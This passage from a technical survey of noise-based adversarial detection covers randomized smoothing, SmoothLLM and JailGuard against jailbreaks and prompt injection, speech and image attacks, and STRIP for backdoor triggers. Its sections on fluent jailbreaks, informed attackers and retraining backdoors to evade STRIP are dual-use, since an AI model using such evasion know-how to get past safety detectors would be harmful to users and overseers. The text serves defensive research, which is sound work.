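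This works even if the attacker knows both classifiers and the size of the noise. In practice, the system can use only a limited number of copies, and an attacker could try to produce a near tie. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, and it returns the wrong winner with at most a chosen probability, such as 0.1%. If the system also flags abstentions, an adversarial input covered by the guarantee has at most that chance of passing on each attempt. An attacker who can resubmit the same image hundreds of times might still succeed.

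The guarantee depends on the natural input, which the detector does not have when it receives an altered one, so it cannot be used to determine whether a particular input is covered. However, a test set can be used to estimate in advance a minimum share of natural images for which the detector would catch every successful attack within ε.

The next table shows what this would mean for ImageNet, using the certified accuracies of Cohen and colleagues with a ResNet-50. The last column is a calculation for a plain classifier that labels 76% of natural images correctly. If the vote is right on only 57% of those images, the vote and the classifier must disagree on at least 19% of them.

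| Length covered (L2) | Noise σ | Natural images covered by the guarantee | Vote's accuracy on natural images | Lowest possible false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% | 19% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% | 32% |

Even an L∞ budget of 2/255 allows perturbations with a length of up to about 3 here, and at that length the guarantee covers only 12% of images. Abstentions would add to the false alarms. At σ = 0.25, the vote abstained on 12% of natural images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

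This detector contains a robust classifier, as expected from Tramèr's theorem. Wherever the guarantee applies, the vote already gives the correct label, so the system could return that label instead of rejecting the input. The vote alone is robust at the full distance ε, not just ε/2, on at least as many images as the combined system. The plain classifier may still reduce mistakes on natural images, since the system accepts a wrong label only if both classifiers make the same error.

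### Covering twice the distance

A detector makes better use of the option to reject if it accepts an input only when the vote's certified radius there is at least ε/2, instead of comparing two labels. By the midpoint argument, any altered version it accepts within ε of a certified natural input must have the correct label.

For the CIFAR-10 attack of length 1.74, the required radius falls to 0.87. With σ = 0.5, the winning label needs a share of only 95.9%, which 166 unanimous copies are enough to establish. The log-odds test already uses 256 copies for each kind and size of noise, so 166 is a practical number. Training a classifier that recognises small images under so much noise is harder.

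On ImageNet, this detector would be robust at a length of 2 on 37% of images, compared with 19% for the vote alone. But it would accept and correctly label only 37% of natural images, while the vote alone labels 57% correctly. The extra protection comes entirely from refusing to label images that lack a large enough certificate.

Published certified results on CIFAR-10 closely fit the predicted factor of two. Tramèr compared a certified classifier from 2020 with a 2021 certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues.

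| Classifier's budget | Certified accuracy of classifier | Detector's budget | Certified accuracy of detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | 8/255 | 37% |
| 8/255 | 33% | 16/255 | 32% |

These figures are several years old, and newer methods may have improved on them. The theorem also does not guarantee this match, because it does not cover how well fast methods perform. Still, the detector efficiently achieved almost exactly what the slow construction would give.

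### Disagreement when the attacker can submit anything

Tramèr's theorem and randomized smoothing both assume that an adversarial input is close to a natural one. Gluch and colleagues drop this assumption and instead limit how much computation each side can use. They prove that every classification task that is easy enough to learn has at least one of the following:

- an attack that fools every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's computing resources, using inputs that such defenders can barely distinguish from natural ones
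- a defence that holds against every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defender's resources.

The defence uses a secret coin toss to choose between two checks. One uses a small group of other defenders to look for suspicious inputs, and the other flags an input if that group's label differs from the main classifier's.

The guarantee is weak in practice. In one numerical example, the defence either keeps the error rate on the attacker's inputs to 25% or flags them at a rate that differs from the natural rate by only 0.00005. Detecting such a small difference would take an enormous number of inputs and would not identify which of them were adversarial.

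The proof also requires every input to have a single correct label, so that when two labels differ, at least one must be wrong. A system that generates text can give two different valid answers, in which case their disagreement is not evidence of an attack.

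## Tests on prompts, images given to language models, speech and planted triggers

Noise tests are harder to apply to language models than to image classifiers. A prompt is a string of characters, so there is no obvious way to add a little noise to it, and two answers can use different words but mean the same thing. Researchers have found ways around both problems, and the resulting tests work well on attacks found by automated search, but much less well on manipulative prompts in ordinary language.

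Adversarial prompts take two main forms. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. A hijacking attack, or prompt injection, hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page, so that the model does the attacker's task instead of the user's. Neither has to be a small change to an innocent prompt, so there is usually no perturbation budget.

### What replaces noise and labels

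The mildest substitute for noise is to change a few characters, which usually leaves a prompt readable. Another option is to replace words with synonyms, which *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) does to detect attacks on text classifiers. The paper explains that an attacker's chosen words work only in combination, so replacing some of them breaks the effect. A detector can also paraphrase the whole prompt, or translate it into another language and back. Heavier rewriting disrupts more attacks, but is also more likely to change an ordinary prompt's meaning.

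Gaussian noise can still be added inside the model, which turns each word or part of a word into a vector of numbers. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) adds noise to these vectors and checks whether the model now refuses. Some draws of noise don't bring back the refusal, so the method searches for noise that does.

The simplest way to compare answers is to sort them into refusals and compliant answers, using keywords or a second model as a judge. This doesn't work for hijacking, because the model refuses neither the user's task nor the attacker's. The alternative is to measure how similar the answers are in meaning.

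Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, sampled up to five answers per prompt from several small models and found harmful answers that a single sample would have missed. If a model complies with a harmful prompt 10% of the time, the chance that it complies at least once in eight answers is 57%. A detector that alters a prompt and compares the resulting answers therefore measures this randomness as well as the effect of the alterations. To separate the two, it would also need several answers to the original prompt.

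### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomized smoothing to prompts. Their method has four steps.

1. Make N copies of the prompt, and in each copy change a share q of the characters at random. The method can insert new characters, swap existing ones for random ones, or replace one continuous stretch.
2. Get the model's answer to every copy.
3. Use a judge to decide which answers are jailbreaks, and take a majority vote.
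4. Return one of the answers that agrees with the vote.

The main target was GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to it. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, both open models. With character swaps and more than six copies, the success rate fell below 1% on both. Even two copies with 10% of the characters swapped reduced the rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. With two copies, the vote counts as a jailbreak only if both answers are harmful.

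Robey and colleagues explain this with an assumption they call k-instability: the attack fails if and only if at least *k* characters of the added string change. If α is the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t)·αᵗ·(1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. For Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of which fall in that string. If five changes are enough to break the attack, about 99% of the copies will fail.

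The vote makes the more common outcome even more likely. With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99% of the time if α is 0.8, but only 15% if α is 0.3. An attack that still works after most edits is therefore more likely to succeed against the vote than against a single altered copy.

Real attacks do not all stop working once *k* characters are changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption that they do by allowing a small share of heavily altered copies to succeed. The result still covers only fragile attacks, unlike the smoothing guarantee for images.

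SmoothLLM also reduces the quality of ordinary answers. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. To avoid this loss, Robey and colleagues propose having the model answer the original prompt whenever the vote detects no jailbreak. As printed, however, this rule would also have the model answer an attack prompt whose altered copies fail to jailbreak it, so the description is probably incomplete.

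Some of SmoothLLM's protection may come from making requests unintelligible. *Gradient Cuff* (2024) found that its edits removed the harmful meaning from many queries, so the model gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. Robey and colleagues noticed that when they changed many characters, the model often replied that the question made no sense. Some judges count that reply as a jailbreak, which understates the protection.

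They also tested an informed attacker, who optimised strings against a simplified, differentiable version of the defence. These strings were no more successful than ordinary attack strings. This is weak evidence that the defence is secure, since the attack may have failed only because the simplified version was a poor substitute for the real one.

### JailGuard

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, a different group from the designers of EPS-AD, compare the meanings of the answers instead of taking a vote. Their detector makes eight altered copies and turns each answer into the average of its word vectors. It then calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of answers, and divides each answer's eight similarities by their sum to form a distribution. Finally, it measures how far these distributions differ, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

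D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)).

It flags a prompt if any two answers have a divergence of at least 0.02, or 0.025 when the altered input is an image. It also flags a prompt if all eight answers are refusals, since these would have almost no divergence.

For example, suppose seven answers are identical and the eighth has a similarity of 0.9 to each. The largest divergence is about 0.0025, so the prompt passes. If the similarity is 0.5, the largest divergence is about 0.13 and JailGuard flags the prompt. A single answer can therefore get a prompt flagged if it is different enough, whereas in SmoothLLM the other seven would outvote it.

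The main test used 4,000 attacks on GPT-3.5 and 6,000 ordinary prompts. The false alarm rates below follow from the published accuracy figures.

| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, character swaps | 45.0% | 6.1% |
| JailGuard, added punctuation | 65.7% | 8.1% |
| JailGuard, insertions aimed at key sentences | 79.2% | 11.6% |
| JailGuard, translation and back | 83.4% | 20.7% |
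| JailGuard, synonyms | 79.3% | 27.5% |
| JailGuard, default mixture | 86.1% | 13.8% |

The default mixture combines added punctuation, targeted insertions and translation. The targeted insertions concentrate on sentences with many frequently repeated words, because long jailbreaks often repeat an invented character's name or the rules of a game.

Much of JailGuard's advantage over SmoothLLM comes from hijacking attacks. When Zhang and colleagues kept JailGuard's altered copies but replaced its divergence measure with a vote based on refusal keywords, the detection rate fell from 86.1% to 41.8%.

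The results are probably somewhat optimistic. The designers chose the mixture and the threshold using 70% of the data, then reported results on all of it. They also kept only attacks that had worked on the target model. This is reasonable for measuring missed attacks, but it excludes attacks that the model already refuses.

For images, the default mixture rotates each copy, blurs it or reduces its number of colour levels. On MiniGPT-4, a model that accepts both pictures and text, it detected 88.3% of 400 attacks and raised false alarms on about 21% of 600 ordinary inputs. This false-alarm rate and the 14% for text are both far above the usual 1% target.

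One experiment tested JailGuard against an attacker who knows how it picks key sentences and adds harmless text full of repeated words to make it pick the wrong ones. The detection rate fell only from 84% to 82.5% with targeted insertions, and from 90% to 84% with targeted replacements. But this attacker interfered only with the choice of sentences. A more direct attacker would search for a prompt whose altered copies all get the same harmful answer.

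### Optimised strings and fluent prompts

Optimised strings are fragile for much the same reason as an adversarial image that lies just across a decision boundary. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* points out that many attacks start with a request the model refuses and refine it until the model complies. A search that stops as soon as the model complies will probably end close to the boundary between compliance and refusal, where a slight change can restore the refusal. The optimised strings also have no meaning that would survive a change in spelling.

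A fluent manipulative prompt might set up a fictional scenario, invent a persona or split a request into innocent-looking parts. Changing a few letters leaves the scenario intact, and so does a good paraphrase. SmoothLLM was therefore less reliable against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites a request until it works. SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

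Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran the best recent test of fluent prompts in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Four of the models refused every prompt without any defence. Almost all the successful jailbreaks were on the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

| Share of attacks that succeed | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | Mask and refill |
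|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% |
| Average of six models | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 10.7% |

Semantic smoothing rewrites a prompt in several ways, such as paraphrasing, summarizing or translating it, and takes a vote over the answers. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced it because character edits lower ordinary performance too much. The last method masks 30% of the prompt, has the model fill in the gaps, and takes a vote over seven such copies. Pratap and colleagues suggest that it fails on fluent prompts because the remaining text largely determines the missing words, so the model restores the attack.

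The table shows that none of these defences gave consistent protection, but it is weaker evidence that they do harm. The largest increase among the 30 comparisons of a model with and without a defence was from 24% to 38%, on Phi-4. Its p-value is about 0.03, but part of the increase may be chance because it was the largest of so many comparisons. The clearest effect was an improvement on Granite, from 56% to 28%, but the same method seemed to make Phi-4 worse.

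The prompts were also fixed attacks. Fluent prompts that circulate in public may be unusually robust, because people tend to share the ones that still work after others have adapted them to new requests and models. This could explain why SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, whose prompts are newly generated by a search.

Tests of how natural a text looks have the same weakness. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. Nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000, but a perplexity filter detected none of the fluent prompts in 3,000 checks.

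### Images given to language models

An image can carry an attack as a faint perturbation, like those used against ordinary classifiers, or as written instructions. Blur or noise may disrupt the perturbation, but large, legible text stays readable under either.

JailGuard did much worse when another group tested it on newer models. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), its AUROC on a mixture of text and image attacks was 0.778 for LLaVA and 0.440 for Qwen2.5-VL. On Qwen2.5-VL, it flagged 64.1% of attacks and 51.9% of ordinary inputs, and the attacks usually produced more consistent answers than the ordinary inputs.

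Some attacks succeeded on nearly every copy, and the model refused others nearly every time. In both cases the answers agreed, so the divergence was low. In another attack, the model began with a long refusal and then complied, which made the answer resemble a full refusal. Rotating an ordinary photograph sometimes changed the model's answer about it.

The re-test is partly unfair to JailGuard because it counts missed attacks that the model refuses, even though these misses do no harm. The original test left such attacks out. The researchers who ran the re-test also warn that their settings for JailGuard may not have been the best. Still, the attacks that succeed every time are the most dangerous, and a divergence test is bound to miss them.

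Stability is more useful when combined with other measurements. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) studied models like CLIP, which score how well an image matches a written description rather than generate text. Their detector compares an image with a fixed set of general descriptions and gives 43 statistics to a small neural network. Two of these measure how much the model's response changes when the detector slightly shifts the image, blurs it or adjusts its contrast.

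On CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, a version of the detector using only the statistics for broad groups of descriptions detected 74.1% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. Adding the two stability measurements raised this to 88.3%, and the full set reached 92.9%. The gain is large, but the test used familiar, small perturbations, and the detector had trained on examples from the same attack.

Attacks designed with the detector in mind were much harder to detect. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, another collection of small photographs, over three such attacks, compared with 0.95 to 1.00 for fixed attacks. Simpler detectors, based on distances between CLIP's image vectors, did worse in the same test, with AUROCs of 0.656 to 0.693 on CIFAR-10.

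### Speech

Sound is easier to test than text because it has a natural form of noise. An attacker can add a faint signal to a recording so that people hear the original sentence but a speech recogniser transcribes another one. *Adversarial Example Devastation and Detection on Speech Recognition System* (2021) adds low-intensity random noise to the recording, transcribes it again, and flags it if the transcript changes by more than a threshold. Noise that weak should barely affect the transcript of ordinary speech, but it can disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen signal and produce a completely different transcript.

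This test avoids the main difficulty with chatbots, whose answers can vary in wording for harmless reasons. A recording normally has one correct transcript, so a large change in the words is suspicious.

For single spoken commands, the test can use a classifier's labels. Rajaratnam (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, fills particular frequency bands with random noise. Combining five bands detected 93.5% of adversarial recordings, and 91.8% of the recordings flagged were adversarial. If the test contained equal numbers of adversarial and natural recordings, about 8% of the natural ones were wrongly flagged.

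### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants in a model, for example by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until an input contains a secret trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of an image. It then gives the label the attacker chose, whatever else the image shows.

An ordinary adversarial perturbation is often fragile under random noise because the attacker fitted it to one image. A planted trigger has to work on any image, so an input that contains one can be unusually stable. A detector for triggers should therefore look for unusual stability instead of fragility.

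Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, use this difference to detect triggers. They superimpose various other images on the input and record the model's predictions. Such a strong change should make the predictions for a natural photograph vary, because each copy now shows parts of two scenes. If the input contains a trigger, the model keeps predicting the attacker's class. The detector measures the randomness of the predictions with the entropy

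H = −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. It averages the entropy over the copies and flags the input if the average is too low.

Suppose a blended copy of a natural photograph gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes. Its entropy is about 1.49 bits. If a copy with a trigger gets 0.99 for the attacker's class and 0.01 for another, its entropy is about 0.08 bits.

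STRIP needs perturbations strong enough to make natural inputs unstable. Under faint noise, most natural images keep their labels, as triggered images do, so a triggered image would not stand out. The log-odds test and JailGuard instead need perturbations that leave natural inputs mostly stable.

Attackers who control the training can evade STRIP by removing the entropy difference it relies on. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes retraining a model so that natural and triggered inputs have nearly identical entropies after blending. In one experiment, this slightly reduced both accuracy on clean images, from 99.1% with ordinary backdoor training to 97.4%, and the trigger's success rate, from nearly 100% to 95.2%.

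*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports another failure of STRIP, on a backdoor that changes the model's structure. The entropies of 20 images were very similar with and without the trigger, and STRIP flagged none of them. Twenty images are too few to give a precise detection rate, but the result shows that some triggers don't produce the entropy difference STRIP relies on.

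### Thresholds on one side or both

Inputs with triggers are unusually stable and fragile perturbations are unusually unstable, so a detector that flags only one extreme will miss one of them. Flagging both extremes can catch both, but it detects fewer attacks than a single threshold on the correct side. Suppose natural scores follow a normal distribution and an attack moves the score by three standard deviations. At a 1% false alarm rate, a single threshold on the correct side detects 75% of attacks, but it would miss almost every attack that moved the score the other way. Two thresholds that split the false alarms equally detect 66% of attacks in either direction.

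This works only if natural inputs rarely have extreme scores in either direction. For JailGuard, very consistent answers are normal because most factual questions have one correct answer. Flagging prompts with low divergence would therefore flag these questions along with the jailbreaks that always succeed. JailGuard's rule for unanimous refusals works better because it uses the content of the answers to separate one group of stable attacks from ordinary prompts.

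A system would probably need two tests to look for both fragile perturbations and triggers, one with faint noise and one with strong blending. Even then, no choice of thresholds would help against a backdoor that makes the natural and triggered distributions match.

### Patches and other inputs built to survive noise

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, such as a printed sticker, that makes a model misread the scene around it. Unlike a trigger, it works on a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker can't control the camera's angle, the lighting or the background, so a practical patch has to work under many conditions. Designing such a patch is similar to the informed attack that averages over noisy copies. A patch that still works after being printed and photographed is likely to survive faint pixel noise, so the log-odds test would probably miss it.

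Other tests are more promising. Blending the image with others might reveal a patch for the same reason it reveals a trigger, if the patch still works when partly transparent. Covering small areas of the image could also help, because the label may change when the patch is hidden, but hiding an important part of an ordinary object can change its label too. Density gradients do not depend on the label's stability, which may be why EPS-AD did fairly well on photographs of faces with adversarial stickers, glasses or masks.

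Speech attackers have a similar problem when they play a recording through a loudspeaker, because the signal has to survive the room's echoes and background noise. An attack that tolerates noise in the sound may not tolerate noise added later, so *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (2021) adds it at a later stage. A recogniser first scores the possible sounds or letters, and a decoder then turns these scores into a sentence. The detector adds carefully chosen noise to the scores and checks whether the sentence changes. It detected both attacks played through the air and attacks fed directly into the recogniser, but an informed attacker could prepare for noise in the scores too.

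## Ordinary inputs that react like adversarial ones, and the cost of testing

Most inputs to a working system are natural, so a detector's usefulness depends heavily on how often it flags them. Some natural inputs react to noise much as adversarial ones do. These may be images the classifier mislabelled, blurred or noisy images, or images of something the classifier never learned to recognise.

### Images the classifier gets wrong

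In *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) make small random changes to an image, such as altering the lighting or covering a rectangle, and count how often the classifier's label changes. On CIFAR-10, their test flagged about 2% of the natural images that the classifier labelled correctly, but about 88% of those it mislabelled. It flagged only 56% of CW images and 68% to 77% of images from three other attacks. On MNIST, it flagged 54% to 69% of mislabelled natural images, depending on the settings, a lower rate than for any attack.

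Wang and colleagues count these detections as successes because they define any mislabelled image as adversarial, but they are false alarms if the goal is to detect tampering. If a classifier mislabels 5% of natural images, the CIFAR-10 figures imply an overall false alarm rate of 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 88% = 6.3%, about three times the rate for correctly labelled images.

Results in *A Few Large Shifts* show a milder version of the same effect. The classifier labelled 92.5% of natural CIFAR-10 images correctly. With the detector set to flag 5% of natural images, the system accepted and correctly labelled 88.7%. The flagged images therefore included about 3.8% of all natural images that were correctly labelled and about 1.2% that were mislabelled. Mislabelled images made up about 24% of the false alarms but only 7.5% of the natural images.

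Mislabelled images probably set off these tests because many of them lie near a decision boundary. This would fit Kalita and Singh's finding that instability barely predicted ordinary mistakes among images with the same margin. Correctly labelled images that the classifier is unsure about should set off a label-change test for the same reason.

The log-odds test seems less prone to this, perhaps because it measures curvature instead of closeness to a boundary. Roth and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 0.2% on the wide ResNet, which mislabels 3.8% of natural images. If the false alarm rate covers the whole test set, the test flagged at most one in 19 of the mislabelled images.

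Some detectors are designed to catch ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) describes one that rejects any image, attacked or not, if the classifier's output is unstable under a set of transformations. This suits a system that only needs to know when not to trust a label, but a rejection is poor evidence of an attack.

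### How thresholds drift

Designers often set a threshold by ranking the scores of *n* natural images. To allow a false alarm rate of α, they use the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest. A new natural image from the same source is equally likely to take any rank, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is at most α. This guarantee does not hold if new images come from a different source.

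*A Few Large Shifts* gives unusually clear measurements of what happens then. Its detector checks whether a network's earlier layers are consistent with its last one, and how the output changes under a few learned transformations, so it is not a random-noise test. The table lists false alarm rates for a threshold set for a 5% rate on clean CIFAR-10 images, and for one reset on natural images with the same alteration.

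| Natural images | Original threshold | Reset threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast changed | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Brightness changed | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Blurred | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelated | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Resetting the threshold works if all the images have the same defect, but a real service receives a mixture. If one image in ten were pixelated and the rest were clean, the original threshold would flag about 12% of natural images. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms, but it would also let through more attacks on clean images.

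The false alarm rate also depends on the amount of degradation. In another experiment, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the rate was 1.05% for inputs with random noise of up to 8/255 that left the label unchanged. At 32/255 it rose to 12.4%.

Other detectors respond differently to the same kind of degradation. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.99 and an accuracy of 96.4% in a test on CIFAR images with Gaussian noise. If the test used equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, the detector's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 3% of the noisy natural ones. The detectors in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019), which try to redraw each digit, almost always flagged corrupted MNIST digits that people can still read. The paper describes this as a success, because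 ordinary classifiers often misclassify those digits.

Long and colleagues' re-test suggested that EPS is also sensitive to harmless noise. Ford and colleagues recommended in 2019 that researchers test defences on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur and other defects. ImageNet-C would be useful for testing both EPS-AD and the log-odds test.

The false alarm rate can change even when images have no visible damage. *USAD* (2026) tests batches of images rather than single images. One of its two components flagged 7.8% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean photographs in the same ten classes. That component also flagged every batch of PGD images and separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.9996, so a higher threshold could remove most of the false alarms. *PASA* (2024) notes that, for detectors in general, the false alarm rate on test images is very unlikely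 to match the rate chosen during calibration.

Small calibration sets add more error. *A Few Large Shifts* repeatedly drew 100 natural images and set a threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. The resulting rates had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points when it used 2,500 images. The ranking method also needs at least 99 natural images to guarantee a false alarm rate of 1%, and 9,999 to guarantee 0.01%. This could be a problem for rare classes in the log-odds test, which has a separate threshold for each pair of predicted and alternative classes. A few dozen calibration images for a class are too few to set a strict threshold.

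### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier must give every input one of its known labels, even an out-of-distribution input, such as a photograph of something absent from its training data. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) find that perturbation lowers the classifier's confidence more for these inputs than for images like those it was trained on.

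Their method takes several small steps in the direction that should lower the confidence, rather than adding random noise, and uses the lowest confidence it reaches as the score. They tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. At a threshold that correctly identified 95% of one group, the plain confidence score misidentified 53% of the other group, and the perturbed score misidentified 38%. The AUROC rose only from 0.872 to 0.882.

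There is less evidence for random perturbations. Chen and colleagues plotted how confidence changed along random directions from four familiar and four unfamiliar images, and it varied more around the unfamiliar ones. They also found that confidence on familiar images drops more as the number of classes grows, and that their method helps less on ImageNet. Natural images from a thousand-class problem may therefore be harder to separate from unfamiliar ones in this way.

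Confidence can fall under perturbation for at least two reasons, and the size of the fall alone doesn't identify which one applies. The direction of the change might identify it, because noise tends to move an attacked image towards its true class. An unfamiliar object has no true class among the available labels, so there is less reason to expect a consistent shift towards one of them. This would be worth testing. The log-odds test currently flags any shift that is unusual for familiar images, whatever caused it.

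EPS has a similar difficulty, because a new kind of picture may also be atypical of the diffusion model's training data. Zhang and colleagues used an ImageNet diffusion model to detect attacks on CIFAR-10, but they took both the natural and the adversarial images from CIFAR-10 and reported only the AUROC. Their result does not show how many CIFAR-10 images a threshold set on ImageNet would flag.

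Whether this confusion matters depends on what the system does next. If nobody has tampered with an unfamiliar X-ray, sending it to a doctor is still reasonable, but blocking the account that submitted it is not.

### Harmless inputs chosen for sensitivity

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) studies harmless inputs that are sensitive by design. A company that hands its model to a hosting provider may want to check that the provider has not altered it. The company sends "fingerprints", inputs whose labels are especially likely to change if someone modifies the model, and compares the answers with those of the original. A dishonest provider that recognises the fingerprints can answer them with the original model and serve everyone else a modified one.

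Sensitivity here means sensitivity to changes in the model, not to noise in the input. The fingerprints are mostly real images with optimised pixel changes, so they are harmless but not ordinary photographs.

Let Δ be the average probability that a modification changes a fingerprint's label, minus the same average for genuine inputs. Hoque and colleagues prove that the best possible detector has a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, of at least

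(1 + |Δ|)/2.

When Δ is positive, the proof idea is to draw one modified model at random and flag the input if that model changes its label. The detection rate minus the false alarm rate is then Δ, which gives the formula. The same argument works if we replace the modified model with a noisy copy of the input, so any difference in flip rates makes two groups at least partly separable.

The guarantee is weak for the study's five kinds of fingerprint, at 53% to 71%. Trained detectors did far better, with average AUROCs between 0.989 and 1.000 when their training data included the method that produced the fingerprints. The kind with the smallest sensitivity gap was among the easiest to detect, so other traces of how the fingerprints were made provided much of the signal. When the method was missing from the training data, the detection rate fell to 54% and 66% for two of the five kinds.

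A version of the fingerprints designed to be harder to recognise changed labels 7.2% of the time, barely more than the 7.1% for genuine inputs. This supports the link between sensitivity and detectability. The study compares fingerprints with genuine inputs, not with adversarial ones. It shows that unusual sensitivity can make a harmless input conspicuous, which is a reason to expect false alarms, but it offers no method for telling harmless sensitivity from an attack.

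### When attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and a detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. Among a million inputs, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 natural inputs. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. The next table applies the same calculation to other rates.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
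|---|---|---|
| 99.1% (log-odds test, wide ResNet, fixed attack) | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 86.1% (JailGuard, text) | 13.8% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 50% |

Improving the detection rate hardly helps, since it is already close to its maximum. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% before half the alarms were correct.

A detector can make a system less accurate overall. In *A Few Large Shifts*, the classifier alone was right on 92.49% of natural images and 25.75% of FGSM images. With the detector set to a 1% false alarm rate, the system handled 91.77% and 71.43% correctly. If rejecting a good image is as bad as accepting an attack, the detector is worth using only when more than about 1.6% of inputs are attacks. That percentage is lower when a successful attack does much more harm than rejecting a good image.

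Running a second test on every flagged input could reduce false alarms. If two tests each had a 1% false alarm rate and their errors were independent, only 0.01% of natural inputs would fail both. But a natural image that is fragile under noise will probably fail a second noise test too, so the second test should measure something different.

Counting alarms per user has the same limitation. With a 1% false alarm rate, a user who submits 100 natural images has only about a 0.3% chance of triggering five or more alarms if the errors are independent, but a user with a noisy camera might trigger dozens.

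### Running cost and cheaper designs

The computation needed for the log-odds test grows in proportion to the number of noisy copies. Testing one image with ten combinations of noise type and size, at 256 copies each, would require 2,560 runs of the classifier. Roth and colleagues found that using only the best combination, with fewer copies, cut the time by about a factor of ten without a large drop in performance.

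EPS-AD runs a diffusion model once per noise level. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 0.043 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 2.369 seconds per ImageNet image. A million images would therefore take about 12 hours for CIFAR-10 and 27 days for ImageNet. The older detectors in the same comparison needed at most 0.07 seconds per ImageNet image. Shrinking the ImageNet images to 128 × 128 pixels cut EPS-AD's time to 0.78 seconds and barely affected its AUROC against the one attack tested. Zhang and colleagues also suggest skipping some noise levels, but leave this to future work.

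Stopping early can save more, because most natural images don't need hundreds of copies. Wang and colleagues use a sequential test, which compares two possible flip rates, a low rate p₀ and a high rate p₁. After *c* label changes in *n* copies, the evidence for the high rate is

p₁ᶜ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶜ / (p₀ᶜ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶜ).

The test flags the image if this ratio is large enough, clears it if the ratio is small enough, and otherwise draws another copy. For example, let p₀ be 5% and p₁ be 30%, with a 0.01% risk of wrongly flagging an image with the low rate and a 1% risk of clearing one with the high rate. Sixteen unchanged labels in a row are then enough to clear an image, and six changed labels in a row are enough to flag one. The strict limit on false alarms adds almost nothing to the number of copies needed to clear stable images. But it only limits errors due to unlucky draws, so the test will still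 flag a natural image whose flip rate really is 30%.

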